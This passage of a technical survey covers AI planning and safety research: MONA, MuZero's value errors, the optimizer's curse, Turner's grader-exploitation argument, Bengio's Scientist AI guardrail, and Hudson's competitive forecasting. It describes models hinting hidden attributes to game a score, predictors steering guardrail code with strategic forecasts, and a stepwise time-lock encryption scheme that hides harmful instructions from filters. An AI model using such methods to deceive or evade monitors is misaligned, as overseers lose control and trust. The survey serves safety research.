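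MONA stopped working when the overseer's judgement depended on results. In another experiment, a model summarised loan applications without stating the applicant's nationality, then decided whether to grant the loan. Nationality helped predict the correct decision, and under ordinary training the model learned to hint at it through the tone of the summary. MONA prevented this. Farquhar and colleagues then replaced the overseer's judgement of each summary with the score that a second, fixed model earned by making the loan decision from it. The hints came back because they raised the score. The overseer now based its reward on what happened in the world, as in Oesterheld's second case, so the agent could again gain from effects that nobody had approved.

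Even when approval doesn't depend on results, the agent gains by making its current step look better to the overseer than it is. MONA also doesn't prevent cheating that takes only one step, such as writing code that stores the expected answer to each test.

The agent's performance then depends heavily on the quality of the approval. *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (Heath, 2026) compares training methods in a small game where an agent should push one box into a hole but can earn more by blocking a camera and pushing in two. Ordinary training led to cheating in 91.5% of games. With ideal approval, calculated from the correct way to play, the agent never cheated and did the intended task 99.9% of the time. With the best approval model Heath trained from examples, it also never cheated, but it did the intended task only 11.9% of the time. Heath trained that agent for 1,536 steps, compared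 with about a million in the original experiments, and attributes most of the shortfall to too little training.

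## Planners that work from learned values alone

The approval model in Heath's experiment gave its agent a learned score for each step. A planner can rely on learned scores much more heavily by simulating hundreds of possible futures and comparing their scores before it acts. MuZero, a game-playing program DeepMind introduced in 2019, plans this way. Its world model learns to predict only rewards, values and moves.

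### How MuZero plans

*Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model* (Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues, 2019) describes a program made of three networks. The representation network turns what the program observes, such as a Go board, into a list of numbers called the hidden state. The dynamics network takes a hidden state and a possible move, and outputs a reward and the next hidden state. The prediction network takes a hidden state and outputs a probability for each move and a value, which is an estimate of future reward (in Go, the likely result of the game).

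To choose a move, MuZero repeats these steps:

1. The search starts from the real position and follows the moves that look most promising so far, until it reaches an imagined position it has not examined.
2. The dynamics network produces a hidden state for that position, and the prediction network gives its value.
3. The search adds this value to a running average for every move on the path.

The program runs 800 rounds of search in a board game, or 50 in an Atari video game, then picks a move, favouring those it tried most often during the search.

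In training, the model simulates five steps of a past game, using the moves that MuZero actually played. All three networks are then adjusted so that their predictions match the recorded rewards, the later results and the moves that the search preferred. The hidden states don't have to describe the board, as long as these predictions are right. Without being given the rules, MuZero matched AlphaZero, an earlier program that had them, at Go, chess and shogi. It also beat the best previous program that had no world model in 42 of 57 Atari games.

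MuZero's decision procedure is a search that never receives a board, a picture or a rule. The hidden states it searches over are also unreadable to people. In *Demystifying MuZero Planning* (2024), Guei, Ju and colleagues trained an extra network to turn these states back into pictures. In Go and the five-in-a-row game Gomoku, the pictures stayed fairly accurate for a few imagined moves but had blurred by the twentieth. In Breakout, an Atari game where the player hits a ball at bricks, the ball was missing even from pictures of the current position.

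The search does receive a forecast of the program's own move. At each imagined position, it follows the move with the highest total of

average value + c × P × √N / (1 + n)

where P is the predicted probability of the move, N is how often the search has visited the position, n is how often it has tried this move there, and c is about 1.25. After 100 visits, an untried move with a probability of 5% gets a bonus of about 0.6. A move with a probability of 60% gets only about 0.15 if it has already taken up 50 of those visits. The forecast therefore matters most at the start, and the values matter more as the search continues. Joyce's condition, that an agent must not use the probability of an act to calculate the act's value, holds for each evaluation. But the forecast still affects which moves the search evaluates at all.

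### Models that are wrong in harmless ways

A model can predict the wrong future and still give the right value. Suppose a door is equally likely to lead to a red room worth 4 or a blue room worth 8. A model that predicts the door always leads to a green room worth 6 is wrong about the room every time, but it gives the door the correct value, because 6 is the average of 4 and 8.

*The Value Equivalence Principle for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Grimm, Barreto and colleagues, 2020) formalizes this idea. A Bellman update calculates a state's value by adding the immediate reward to the average value of the next state, usually with a small discount for delay. Two models are value equivalent for a given set of policies and a given set of ways to score states if they produce the same Bellman update for every combination of policy and scoring.

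A model is equivalent to the true one only for particular sets of policies and scorings. If a new goal makes the red room worth 0, the door's true value drops to 4, but the model still gives 6. As designers add policies and scorings to the sets, fewer models qualify, and once the sets include every policy and scoring, only the true model does. A planner that might be given any goal therefore needs a complete model.

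*Proper Value Equivalence* (Grimm, Barreto and colleagues, 2021) sets a weaker requirement for an agent with a fixed goal. The model has to give the correct long-run value of each policy, but its individual updates may be wrong. Many models can meet this requirement even if it covers every policy. They can predict anything about the background of an image, for example. The best plan in any of these models is also the best plan in the real environment. The paper shows that MuZero's training roughly pushes its model towards meeting this requirement.

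These planners are guaranteed to find the best policy only if the model gives correct values for every policy that picks a fixed action in each state. If the requirement omits even one such policy, the model can give it any value, and that policy may be the best one. MuZero learns only from games it has played, so its training omits nearly all of these policies.

Voelcker, Pedan and colleagues (2025) later proved, in *Calibrated Value-Aware Model Learning with Probabilistic Environment Models*, that MuZero's training method can favour a wrong model over a correct one when the model makes random predictions. Suppose the door leads to the blue room 70% of the time, so its true value is 6.8, and the model can predict only a red or a blue room. Training squares the difference in value between one predicted room and one real room. A correct model, which predicts blue 70% of the time, has an average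 squared error of 6.72. A model that always predicts blue has an average squared error of only 4.8, so training favours that model and the door's estimated value rises to 8.

Subtracting the variance of the model's own predictions fixes this. In this example, it lowers the correct model's score to 3.36 and leaves the other at 4.8. The original MuZero avoids the problem because its model is deterministic, so it can represent the door's outcome as a single hidden state worth 6.8. Voelcker and colleagues also find that the method can distort the values of individual states even when the model is perfect. They recommend learning those values separately.

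World models that ignore the details of the world can still support good plans. *VPFlow* (Hu and Xu, 2026) trains a planner from recordings of robots and simulated animals. It treats a later moment in each recording as the goal, so the number of steps to the goal is known, and it trains the world model only to predict values calculated from that number. Across 17 sets of recordings, the planner reached its goals 63.2% of the time, compared with 32.9% for the best earlier method without a world model.

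Hu and Xu also trained versions that had to predict the next hidden state accurately. These predicted it far better but planned no better on any of the four tasks tested. The success rate fell from 78.4% to 28.0% on one task and from 79.2% to zero on another. On the task where it fell to zero, the network had learned hidden states that were easy to predict because they contained almost no information. State-predicting models usually have safeguards against this, but theirs had none, so the drop to zero is weak evidence against predicting states in general.

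### Values away from familiar behaviour

In *What model does MuZero learn?* (2023), He, Moerland and colleagues measured how accurate MuZero's model is for behaviour that was rare in its training. They trained agents to balance a pole on a cart, land a spacecraft and play Breakout, then compared the reward the model predicted for a series of actions with the reward those actions earned. Errors grew with the number of imagined steps, even for the agent's usual behaviour, and were larger for actions the agent was unlikely to take. In the pole and spacecraft tasks, models saved early in training also gave very inaccurate evaluations of the policies the same agents learned later, so a search using an early model would have had little chance of finding those better policies.

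He and colleagues then gave every move the same probability in the search, which removed the forecast of the agent's own move. They also replaced the learned values at the end of each path with random play inside the model, to test the model alone. This search failed completely in the spacecraft task and in Breakout. In the pole task, it worked somewhat, but much worse than a search using the true rules. Restoring the forecast led the search back to familiar moves, where the model was more accurate. The forecast protects the planner from some of its model's errors but also keeps it close to what it already does.

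More recent planners have similar trouble. TD-MPC2, a planner for simulated robots, predicts a few steps ahead and adds a learned value for everything after that. *TD-M(PC)²* (Lin, Wang and colleagues, 2025) compared those values with the rewards the robots actually received. The values were 15% too high for a one-legged robot that only had to stand, 231% too high for a trotting dog and 2,159% too high for a running humanoid.

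Lin and colleagues explain why an agent often doesn't discover such errors by acting on them, unlike the auction agent, which does so when it tests a hypothesis that overstates reward. The learned values describe a simple policy that acts without looking ahead, but the planner chooses the actions that go into the training data. Suppose the simple policy would walk into an overvalued dead end. If the planner sees a better route, it never enters the dead end, so the error stays in the learned values. Later, the planner may start from a place where the better route is out of reach, and the same error will lead it into the dead end.

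The paper's solution is to train the simple policy to stay close to the planner's recorded actions, so that the learned values describe behaviour the system has tried. This took fewer than ten lines of new code and improved performance, especially on complex humanoid robots.

Learned values can also be too low. *Dream-MPC* (2026) tested a version of TD-MPC2 that had trained without its planner. When a much stronger policy controlled a running dog, this version's value network gave nearly the same low estimate for every run, apparently because its training had never included actions that good. An agent that chose by these values could keep avoiding the better actions, like the agent that always went left. A planner that also tries random actions has a chance of finding them.

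### Values that assume impossible choices

Learned values can be wrong for reasons other than unfamiliar behaviour. In Q-learning, a common method of learning action values, the agent updates an action's value to the reward it received plus the highest value available in the next state. This assumes that the agent can take the best action in every later state. In *Non-delusional Q-learning and Value Iteration*, Lu, Schuurmans and Boutilier (2018) show that this assumption can fail when a formula or network calculates the values, because there may be no setting of its parameters that lets the agent make all those choices. They call the resulting error delusional bias.

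Their example amounts to a row of four rooms. In each room, the agent can leave or go on. Leaving room 1 pays 0.3 and has a 10% chance of taking the agent to room 4. Going on from room 4 pays 2, and nothing else pays anything. The agent calculates its action values from two adjustable numbers, v and w:

| Room | Value of going on | Value of leaving |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.8w | v |
| 2 | 0.8w | 0 |
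| 3 | −w | 0 |
| 4 | −w | v |

The ideal plan is to go on in every room and collect 2. But the agent goes on in room 2 only if w is positive, and in room 3 only if w is negative, so no value of w produces this plan. The best available policy is to leave room 1 and go on if the agent lands in room 4, which earns 0.3 + 0.1 × 2 = 0.5 on average.

Q-learning doesn't find this policy. A negative w makes going on from room 3 look good, so the update raises the value of going on from room 2. That requires a higher w, which lowers the values in rooms 3 and 4. In Lu and colleagues' version, where the agent takes random actions half the time as it learns, w settles at about −0.235 and v at about 0.279. In room 4, the learned value of going on is 0.235 and that of leaving is 0.279, so the agent leaves without taking the reward of 2. Its policy earns only 0.3.

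This is delusional reasoning, because the agent's own learning method produced the false values. In Douglas and colleagues' work, the model trained on card games undervalued a good first move because it predicted that it would choose badly later. Q-learning here instead bases its values on later choices that the agent can't make. More data or computing power would not help, and a larger network would still be unable to represent some combinations of choices.

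Lu and colleagues repair the method by storing conditions with each value. For going on from room 3, the agent keeps a value that applies only if w is negative. When an update would combine this value with going on from room 2, which needs a positive w, the algorithm discards the combination. It keeps several values for each action, each with its own conditions, and at the end chooses the best set that one policy can satisfy. This removes the bias completely. The parts of the learning process have to pass these conditions to one another, but once the agent has found a consistent policy, it can act on plain action values again.

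Checking the conditions exactly is practical for simple formulas but not for large neural networks. *ConQUR* (Su, Ooi and colleagues, 2020) replaces the check with a penalty. It records the choices that earlier updates assumed, and penalises the network whenever the network now gives another action a higher value. This improved results on a range of Atari games, sometimes by a large margin. This suggests that delusional bias affects ordinary networks too, though the penalty may also have helped in other ways, such as making training more stable.

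### Picking the highest estimate

The winner's curse, which made the purchasing program overestimate its chosen supplier, grows with the number of options. Suppose all the options are equally good and each estimate has a random error with a standard deviation of 1. The best-looking of 10 options will appear about 1.5 better than it is, the best-looking of 100 about 2.5 better, and the best-looking of 1,000 about 3.2 better. Decision analysts also call it the optimizer's curse.

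In this case, the planner is disappointed but loses nothing, since every option is equally good. It can lose a lot when some estimates are less reliable than others. Suppose the true values of options vary around 0 with a standard deviation of 5. One option has an estimate of 10 with an error of 1, and another has an estimate of 12 with an error of 10. If the true values and the errors follow bell curves, the best corrected value is

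estimate × 25 / (25 + error²)

This gives 9.6 for the first option and 2.4 for the second. A procedure that sees only 10 and 12 picks the second, which is worth 7.2 less on average.

The agent's estimator could correct its estimates before passing them on, and the decision procedure could then safely pick the larger number. But the estimator would need accurate figures for how much options usually vary and how reliable each estimate is. If it put the error on the second option at 2 instead of 10, it would pass on 10.3, and the decision procedure would choose wrongly again and be unable to detect the mistake.

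He et al. found that MuZero's model is least accurate for unfamiliar actions, which makes a wide search risky. Suppose 100 familiar plans are each worth 0 and estimated with a typical error of 0.1, while 100 unfamiliar plans are each worth −1 and estimated with a typical error of 1. On average, the highest estimate will be about 0.25 among the familiar plans and about 1.5 among the unfamiliar ones, so the planner will usually choose an unfamiliar plan and lose 1. With only two plans of each kind, the highest estimates would average about 0.06 and −0.44, and the planner would usually choose a familiar plan.

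MuZero has some protection from errors in its learned values because its search compares averages over many imagined positions. Guei and colleagues found that in Go, averages over 15 or 30 imagined steps were much more accurate than single values, probably because overestimates and underestimates balanced out. Averaging made little difference in Pong, where most errors were in the same direction. Longer searches improved MuZero's play at Go and Gomoku, but its results at Breakout and Ms. Pacman fell once the search reached thousands of imagined moves. Guei and colleagues suggest that errors in the values eventually outweighed the benefit of looking further ahead.

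### Plans that fool the rater

Random errors are only part of the danger, since a planner may also search for plans that exploit them. In 2022, the AI safety researcher Alex Turner argued on these grounds against designs in which an actor proposes plans and a grader rates them. Designers who want diamonds might build a grader that estimates how many diamonds a plan will produce, and an actor that wants the highest possible rating. Turner argues that this actor doesn't want diamonds, and that it has an incentive to look for any strange plan that would trick the grader into giving an enormous rating.

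Turner compares two children whose mother wants them to work hard at school. One child cares about working hard. The other cares about doing whatever his mother would judge to be hard work, so he gains from deceiving her. The child who values hard work can also compare plans and reject bad ones. He leaves friends who are chatting about a video game because he expects the conversation to distract him in class. He uses his judgement to help him work hard, rather than aiming for plans that get a high rating.

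The argument holds even if the grader is a calculation inside the agent, such as what a wise person would conclude after long thought, and the actor has no physical grader to tamper with. It isn't an argument against using ratings as rewards in training, because an agent that learns from ratings may not end up wanting high ratings. Turner applies it to approval-directed agents unless they have very few actions to choose from. An agent that can submit three paragraphs of English, for example, has an enormous number of ways to mislead its overseer.

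One objection is that the argument is too broad, because some graders can't be exploited. For example, a grader could give 1 to a single, exactly described harmless action and 0 to everything else. Turner accepts this, but points out that such a grader is useful only if people already know exactly what they want the agent to do. The difficulty arises when they want a plan they couldn't have come up with themselves.

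Another critic argues that careful evaluators could protect themselves. Turner had imagined people spending 5,000 years judging a plan that damaged their minds so that they gave it a huge rating. The critic would spend the first 4,999 years improving the evaluators and their tools, then refuse to look at any plan that still seemed unsafe. Turner replies that a wide enough search will find any weakness left in this procedure. A third reply is that charities already deal with applicants who write proposals to impress them, by checking proposals more carefully. Turner thinks this is sensible when such applicants already exist, but sees no reason to build one into a system.

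Some critics also doubt that designers can avoid the problem by giving up on high ratings. They argue that if planning makes AI systems more capable, people will build systems that plan, and someone will have to find a way to make them safe. Turner agrees that planning is useful and says he has no general way to get its benefits without its risks. He argues that an agent that cares about its goal would avoid thoughts likely to mislead it, while one that cares about ratings would seek them out. But people who care about the truth still fall for scams and cults, sometimes because of ideas they came up with themselves. Turner accepts that such ideas may be more common than he had thought.

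One suggestion is for the agent to pick plans at random, with higher-rated plans more likely to be picked, instead of always choosing the highest-rated one. This may help if the ratings are close together, but not if the grader greatly overrates one plan. Under a common version of the rule, each plan's probability is proportional to e raised to the power of its rating. If 1,000 accurately rated plans have a rating of 10 and one overrated plan has a rating of 20, the agent picks the overrated plan about 96% of the time.

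The optimizer's curse supports part of Turner's argument, because an extensive search can find large errors even if nobody intends it to. It gives less support to his distinction between the two children. A planner that cares about diamonds but compares a million plans using unreliable estimates of how many diamonds each will produce will also tend to choose a plan it has overestimated. To do better, it has to recognise that its estimates are unreliable and either limit its search or correct them.

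### Choosing the best of many samples

Hu and Xu tested the effect of limiting the search. Their system includes a policy trained to produce actions like those in the recordings. The policy starts from a random input, and different inputs lead to different actions. The planner can search over these inputs, which limits it to actions the policy might produce, or over all possible actions. In both cases, it scores each candidate by using the learned values to estimate how much closer the candidate would bring the agent to the goal.

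They used a standard method called CEM, which samples many candidates, keeps those with the highest scores, samples more candidates near them and repeats. They compared it with their own method, which gradually changes the best random inputs it has found. The table gives the average success rate over 30 sets of recordings:

| How the planner chose | Success rate |
|---|---|
| The policy's own action, with no search | 28.0% |
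| CEM over all actions | 10.0% |
| CEM over the policy's inputs | 40.2% |
| Hu and Xu's method over the policy's inputs | 52.1% |

The unrestricted search did worse than no search at all. Hu and Xu attribute this to unfamiliar actions that received falsely high scores. The two CEM results support their explanation, since only the range of candidates differed between them. On the three tasks where they varied the length of the restricted search, longer searches generally did better.

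The restricted planner still chose by score, which suggests that a system can benefit from an imperfect score if it compares only candidates for which the score is fairly reliable. But the restriction depends on the policy, which contains knowledge about familiar behaviour that is missing from the scores. The restriction also limits the planner to actions like those in the recordings, so the planner may miss a better action that nobody has recorded.

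Another approach is to check a plan after the search has chosen it. *A Plan or an Adversarial Example?* (2026) measures how often CEM and another common planner choose plans that succeed only in the model's predictions. The world models it tests can't detect these plans, and keeping each action within its allowed range removes only some of them. The proposed check infers the actions that would connect the predicted states, then compares them with the planned actions. If a model predicts only one state for every five actions, the check can recover the sum of the five actions but not each one.

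This check needs access to the imagined states, so a planner that receives only scores can't carry it out. The check may also be unsuitable for models like Hu and Xu's, whose imagined states needn't resemble real ones.

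## A predictor kept apart from the agent

A learned value mixes a forecast of what will happen with a judgement of how good it would be. Scientist AI, a design by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and colleagues, keeps the two apart. One component, the predictor, only estimates how likely statements are to be true. Separate code, which people can read and check, queries the predictor and uses its estimates to allow or block actions.

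*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) proposed the design. It argues that the greatest danger comes from systems that have both superhuman abilities and goals, and that a system that only explains and predicts could provide many of the same benefits. Such a system could help scientists, check the actions that other AI agents propose, and help researchers build more capable AI safely. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) then set out the design mathematically.

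### From a text to an allowed action

Most AI models train on text full of claims, requests and attempts to persuade, and a model that learns to continue such text may also learn to imitate the goals behind it. Scientist AI's developers would therefore sort the data into two kinds before training. Direct measurements, the results of running code and proven theorems would count as facts. Everything else would be labelled as something that someone said. LawZero's *The Case for Scientist AI* gives the example of a claim that global average temperatures will rise by at least 1.5°C by 2035. The dataset would record who made the claim and in what context, and the predictor would have to estimate how likely the claim is to be true.

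During training, the predictor must treat a claim's truth as one possible explanation for why someone made it. It therefore learns to distinguish "the company said its product is safe" from "the product is safe". For hard questions, a second trained component generates intermediate statements, such as the steps of a proof, and the predictor estimates the probability of each.

The right answer to any question is the probability that follows from the dataset and a fixed set of starting assumptions. Bengio and colleagues call a predictor honest if it aims only at this probability. An honest predictor can still be mistaken, for example if it has too little data.

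The code around the predictor determines how its estimates are used. Lu and Bengio (2026), in *AI Safety*, describe an agent that proposes installing a software patch. The predictor estimates how likely the patch is to fix the fault, interrupt an essential service or create a new weakness. The code compares these estimates with limits people have set, then allows the patch, requests human approval or blocks it.

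The 2026 paper gives an exact rule for releasing the predictor's own answers. The designers first specify a harm. For each answer, the code compares the log-odds of that harm if the system releases the answer with the log-odds if it stays silent. The log-odds of a probability p is ln(p / (1 − p)). The code withholds the answer if releasing it would raise the log-odds by a set amount or more. This makes the rule stricter when the harm is rare than when it is about 50% likely. Going from 1% to 2% raises the log-odds by 0.70, while going from 50% to 51% raises them by only 0.04. With a limit of 0.5, the code would withhold the first answer and release the second, although each adds one percentage point of risk.

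### Training that ignores consequences

Forecasts can change the events they are about. If a respected system announces that a bank will fail, customers may withdraw their money and cause the failure. Training that rewards announcements for coming true could therefore favour predictors that cause bank failures.

Consequence-invariant training is meant to prevent this. The training process may not reward, penalise or select a predictor because of what releasing its answers does, is expected to do or ought to do. The predictor learns from a fixed dataset. Developers can add later events to the dataset for a new round of training, but they can't use those events to choose between versions of the current predictor.

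The predictor may still forecast the effects of its own answers. It treats each answer as an intervention, much as Ortega and colleagues' corrected imitator treated its past plays. For example, it can predict that an announcement would cause withdrawals without taking the announcement as evidence that the bank was already weak.

Bengio and colleagues use a simple example to show why accuracy alone isn't enough. A marker on a number line moves one step left or right each turn. The chance that it moves right equals the probability the predictor announces, as long as that is between 1/4 and 3/4, so every forecast in this range is correct. A predictor could therefore steer the marker toward 5 with perfectly accurate forecasts, by announcing 3/4 whenever the marker is below 5 and 1/4 whenever it is above.

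The formal definition of consequence-invariance uses symmetry. Left and right are interchangeable here, so an invariant predictor must give the same probability of moving right at any position as it gives of moving left at the mirror-image position. If it gives a 3/4 probability of moving right at 3, it must give a 1/4 probability of moving right at −3. The steering predictor gives 3/4 at both positions, so it is not invariant.

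A predictor that always steered the marker back to 0 would pass, because 0 is its own mirror image. So the protection depends on how many such symmetries the real world has, which Bengio and colleagues don't analyse. They require invariance only of the training process, because a partly trained predictor will nearly always make some lopsided errors. They acknowledge that outsiders would find this invariance hard to test.

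Under these conditions, a predictor can't lower its training error by influencing events, because the events it could influence are not in the dataset. The conditions also require that nobody chose the data or the starting assumptions to produce a particular effect. A company that released several predictors and kept the one whose customers were happiest would be selecting for consequences, even though no single training run had done so.

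As a further precaution, Bengio and colleagues' 2025 paper suggests asking the predictor about an imagined world where it doesn't exist or has no effect. An election forecast made this way couldn't take its own influence into account, but it would describe an election in which nobody had read the forecast.

### How rare a dangerous predictor would be

Training could still produce a dangerous predictor by accident. Bengio and colleagues count a predictor as dangerous if its answers would raise the chance of the specified harm above a set limit even after the code has withheld the ones it flags. They prove that

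P(training produces a dangerous predictor) ≤ C × R

Suppose all possible predictors are grouped by their training error. R is the largest share of dangerous predictors in any group before training, and C is the most that training can multiply that share in any group. If R were one in a billion and C were 1,000, the chance that training produces a dangerous predictor would be at most one in a million.

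The proof takes only a few lines of algebra. The argument therefore depends almost entirely on whether C and R are small, and nobody can calculate either in practice. Bengio and colleagues argue that R is small because serious harm requires many coordinated errors. Their example is a predictor that checks a mental-health chatbot's messages. For 100 users to be harmed, the predictor might have to approve 100 damaging messages to each. If each error had a 1 in 100 chance and the errors were independent, the chance of making all 10,000 errors would be 1 in 10^20,000.

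The paper offers this number only as an illustration, and the theorem doesn't assume that errors are independent. But the errors could easily share a cause. If the predictor wrongly classed growing dependence on a chatbot as harmless, that one error could lead it to approve all 10,000 messages, and the chance of disaster would be about the same as the chance of that error. The paper acknowledges that its estimate can fail if harmful errors have little effect on training error. It also doesn't rule out a hidden process in the network that gives reasonable explanations while distorting the answers that matter for safety.

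The argument for C is that no training signal points towards dangerous predictors, so training could favour them only by coincidence. This is plausible if the developers meet the conditions on training, but it is still an assumption about how large networks learn.

With unlimited computing power, the predictor would approach the ideal probabilities, and C and R would no longer matter. The rule for releasing answers could still fail, because it checks them one at a time. Suppose a harm has a one-in-a-million chance, and the code releases 100 answers that each raise its log-odds by just under a limit of 0.1. If the effects add up, the chance of harm rises to about 2%. Bengio and colleagues therefore assume separately that the whole series of answers is safe.

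Their 2026 paper reports no experiments and doesn't include a finished method for sorting the training text. It suggests a test that could prove the argument wrong, in which researchers would train many predictors and search for dangerous ones among those with similar training error. Finding many would show that R is not small, but finding none wouldn't prove that it is. LawZero, the non-profit organisation that Bengio founded in Montreal to build Scientist AI, plans to demonstrate its first working products in 2027, according to Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?*. In July 2026, LawZero (2026) announced that the chip maker NVIDIA had donated computing resources for training and evaluating Scientist AI's main components.

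### How much influence fits into one word

This case for safety depends on how developers train the predictor. Limiting the predictor to short messages could not replace that training. The economists Emir Kamenica and Matthew Gentzkow show why in *Bayesian Persuasion* (2011), using the example of a prosecutor who can send only one of two messages.

Suppose 1,000 defendants come before a judge, and 300 are guilty. The judge convicts anyone who is at least 50% likely to be guilty. The prosecutor wants as many convictions as possible. She chooses how to investigate, but the judge knows her method and she must report the result truthfully. Without an investigation, the judge would acquit everyone, because each defendant is only 30% likely to be guilty. An investigation that always found the truth would lead to 300 convictions.

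The prosecutor can do better with a less accurate investigation. It returns "convict" for all 300 guilty defendants and for 300 of the 700 innocent ones, and "acquit" for the other 400. After hearing "convict", the judge calculates

P(guilty given "convict") = 300 / (300 + 300) = 50%

and convicts. The prosecutor gets 600 convictions, so the judge convicts 60% of defendants when only 30% are guilty.

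The judge decides only 700 of the 1,000 cases correctly, the same number as by acquitting everyone, even though nobody has lied and the judge has made no mistake in reasoning. Longer messages would not give the prosecutor more influence, because the judge has only two possible decisions and two messages are enough to control them. A stricter judge would limit her more, and one who required 90% certainty would convict at most 333 defendants.

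A predictor could mislead the code in the same way. Suppose an agent proposes 1,000 actions, 300 of them harmful, and the code blocks any action with more than a 10% chance of harm. A predictor that could recognise every harmful action might still forecast a 9.9% chance of harm for the 700 harmless actions and 77 of the harmful ones, and 100% for the other 223. The code would allow those 77 harmful actions. The predictor would still pass a calibration check, which compares forecasts with how often the predicted events happen, because 77 of the 777 actions with a 9.9% forecast are harmful.

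Scientist AI's training target rules out such forecasts, because it requires the predictor to give the right probability for each action given all its evidence, not just to be right on average across a group. But this helps only if training has brought the predictor close to the target, and code that receives only the forecasts can't check whether it has.

### Forecasts that decide which action gets tested

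A simpler way to encourage honesty is to reward accurate forecasts. In *Joint Scoring Rules*, Hudson (2025) explains why this fails when the forecasts also determine what people do.

His example is an intensive-care unit that gives extra care to patients whose predicted risk of death is over 70%. For one type of patient, the risk is 90% without extra care and 20% with it. No forecast can be correct for these patients, because a forecast above 70% leads to extra care, which lowers the risk to 20%, and a forecast of 70% or less leads to no extra care, which leaves the risk at 90%.

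Suppose the unit scores forecasts with the Brier score, the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, where death counts as 1 and survival as 0. Lower scores are better. A forecast of 71% leads to extra care and scores 0.42 on average. A forecast of exactly 70% leads to no extra care and scores 0.13 on average, the best available. A predictor trained to get the best score therefore forecasts 70%, and 90% of these patients die.

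The unit could ask for two forecasts instead, one with extra care and one without, and choose the option with the lower risk. Neither forecast would then affect its own accuracy. But the unit can score only the forecast for the option it chooses. Honest forecasts of 20% with care and 90% without it have average scores of 0.16 and 0.09, because death without care is more certain than survival with it. The predictor can get the better score, 0.09, by announcing 90% without care and 95% with it. The unit then gives no extra care, so the false forecast is never tested.

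Hudson is responding to a 2010 proof by Abraham Othman and Tuomas Sandholm that no scoring rule treating all outcomes alike can keep a single predictor honest if the decision-maker always picks the option with the best forecast. The unit could give extra points for survival, but in more complicated decisions the designers would have to say how much they value every possible outcome.

Another solution is for the agent to choose at random some of the time, so that every forecast might be tested. Oesterheld and colleagues' inductive agent similarly tests promised rewards by experience. But a hospital can't withhold care from patients to check a forecast, and if the tests were very rare, training would require a huge amount of data.

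### Predictors that compete

Hudson's solution is to use at least two predictors and score each by how much more accurate it is than the others. He proves that if the decision-maker judges each action by the most favourable forecast any predictor gives for it, honest forecasting is a Nash equilibrium. In every equilibrium, the decision-maker takes the action it would prefer if it knew the truth, and all the predictors are honest about that action.

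Suppose that in the intensive-care unit, predictor A falsely announces a 95% risk if extra care is given, while predictor B honestly announces 20%. The unit uses B's more favourable forecast and gives the care. A's average Brier score is 0.72, which is 0.56 worse than B's 0.16. If both announce 95%, the unit doesn't give the care and they tie. But either could switch to 20%, get the unit to give the care, and win by 0.56, so both announcing 95% isn't an equilibrium.

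A predictor no longer gains by steering the unit towards a more predictable outcome, because doing so improves both predictors' scores equally. Hudson also proves that among scoring rules that treat all outcomes alike, only this kind of competition can keep predictors honest and lead to the best action.

The proof assumes that all the predictors know the true probabilities. If they all make the same mistake, none of them can score higher by correcting the others. They may also be somewhat wrong about actions that nobody takes. If two copies of one predictor both reason like the functional reasoner in the twins' dilemma, each will expect the other to lie whenever it lies, so neither will expect to win by switching to the truth. Lying together neither raises nor lowers their scores, so a goal unrelated to the score could determine what they report.

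Hudson tested competitive scoring on small neural networks that forecast which of eight outcomes would follow each of eight actions. He deliberately trained them in a way that rewarded steering the choice of action. With ordinary scoring, a network became very accurate about the chosen action, but its accuracy across all the actions fell sharply after some early progress, and the simulated user's results stopped improving. With competitive scoring, accuracy and the user's results both kept rising. Competition between two slightly different forecasts from one network also undid steering the network had already learned, and did so faster than training on cases where forecasts had no influence.

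Scientist AI's developers avoid this conflict of interest in another way, by not scoring the predictor on the results of the actions it recommends. But the code around the predictor can still choose a harmful forecast. Bengio and colleagues want the code to release a forecast that stays correct after people have reacted to it. If none exists, they suggest releasing the one that comes closest. In the intensive-care unit, that is 70%, which misses the true risk by 20 percentage points, whereas anything higher misses by more than 50. So honest estimates would lead the code to release the deadliest forecast. If the unit gives no extra care when it receives no forecast, the rule for withholding answers won't help, because releasing 70% is no more harmful than releasing nothing. The designers would have to write the code to query the predictor about each treatment separately.

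### Instructions hidden in ordinary text

The predictor also checks other AI systems, which may be working against it. In *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment*, Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2025) prove that some systems can defeat any efficient filter that examines only their inputs or outputs.

In their main result, the filter screens prompts before they reach a language model that nobody trusts. The attack works as follows:

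1. The attacker encrypts a harmful instruction, which turns it into digits that look random.
2. A program that writes harmless prompts normally chooses its words at random. The attacker supplies the encrypted digits in place of the random ones, so the program writes what looks like an ordinary prompt.
3. The language model works backwards from the words to the digits.
4. The digits also contain a puzzle whose answer is the key. The model solves it, decrypts the instruction and follows it.

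The proof uses time-lock puzzles, which are quick to create but slow to solve. The filter would have to solve the puzzle to notice anything unusual, and it doesn't have time. A well-known kind requires repeatedly squaring a number, each time keeping only the remainder after dividing by a large number n. Suppose n is 77, the starting number is 2 and the puzzle requires ten squarings. The results are 4, 16, 25, 9, 4, 16, 25, 9, 4 and finally 16. Someone who knows that 77 is 7 × 11 can take a shortcut. Ten squarings raise 2 to the power of 1,024, and dividing 1,024 by (7 − 1) × (11 − 1) = 60 leaves a remainder of 4, so the answer is 2⁴ = 16. With a large enough n, only the puzzle's creator knows the two factors, and everyone else has to do all the squarings.

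This result assumes that time-lock puzzles exist and that the filter runs much faster than the model. Ball and colleagues consider the second assumption realistic, because a filter as powerful as the model could replace it. They also prove versions of the result for stronger filters, whose running time can grow as any fixed power of the problem's size. If the attacker and the model share a secret key, the proof needs only one-way functions, which are easy to compute and hard to reverse. If the attacker instead uses a key that the model has published, the proof needs public-key encryption. These assumptions are unproven but standard in cryptography.

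Another theorem concerns filters that read the model's answers. For any harmless model, there is another model, and a way for answers to be harmful, such that no efficient filter can tell the two models' answers apart, even if the filter runs for longer than the model. The theorem again assumes that time-lock puzzles exist. Whether an answer is harmful depends on a hidden message that neither the filter nor the model can check for.

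*On the Limits of Support-Preserving Alignment and Bounded Filtering* (2026) studies related limits in systems that combine such filters with safety training that can make harmful outputs unlikely but not impossible.

### Whether hidden messages defeat the guardrail

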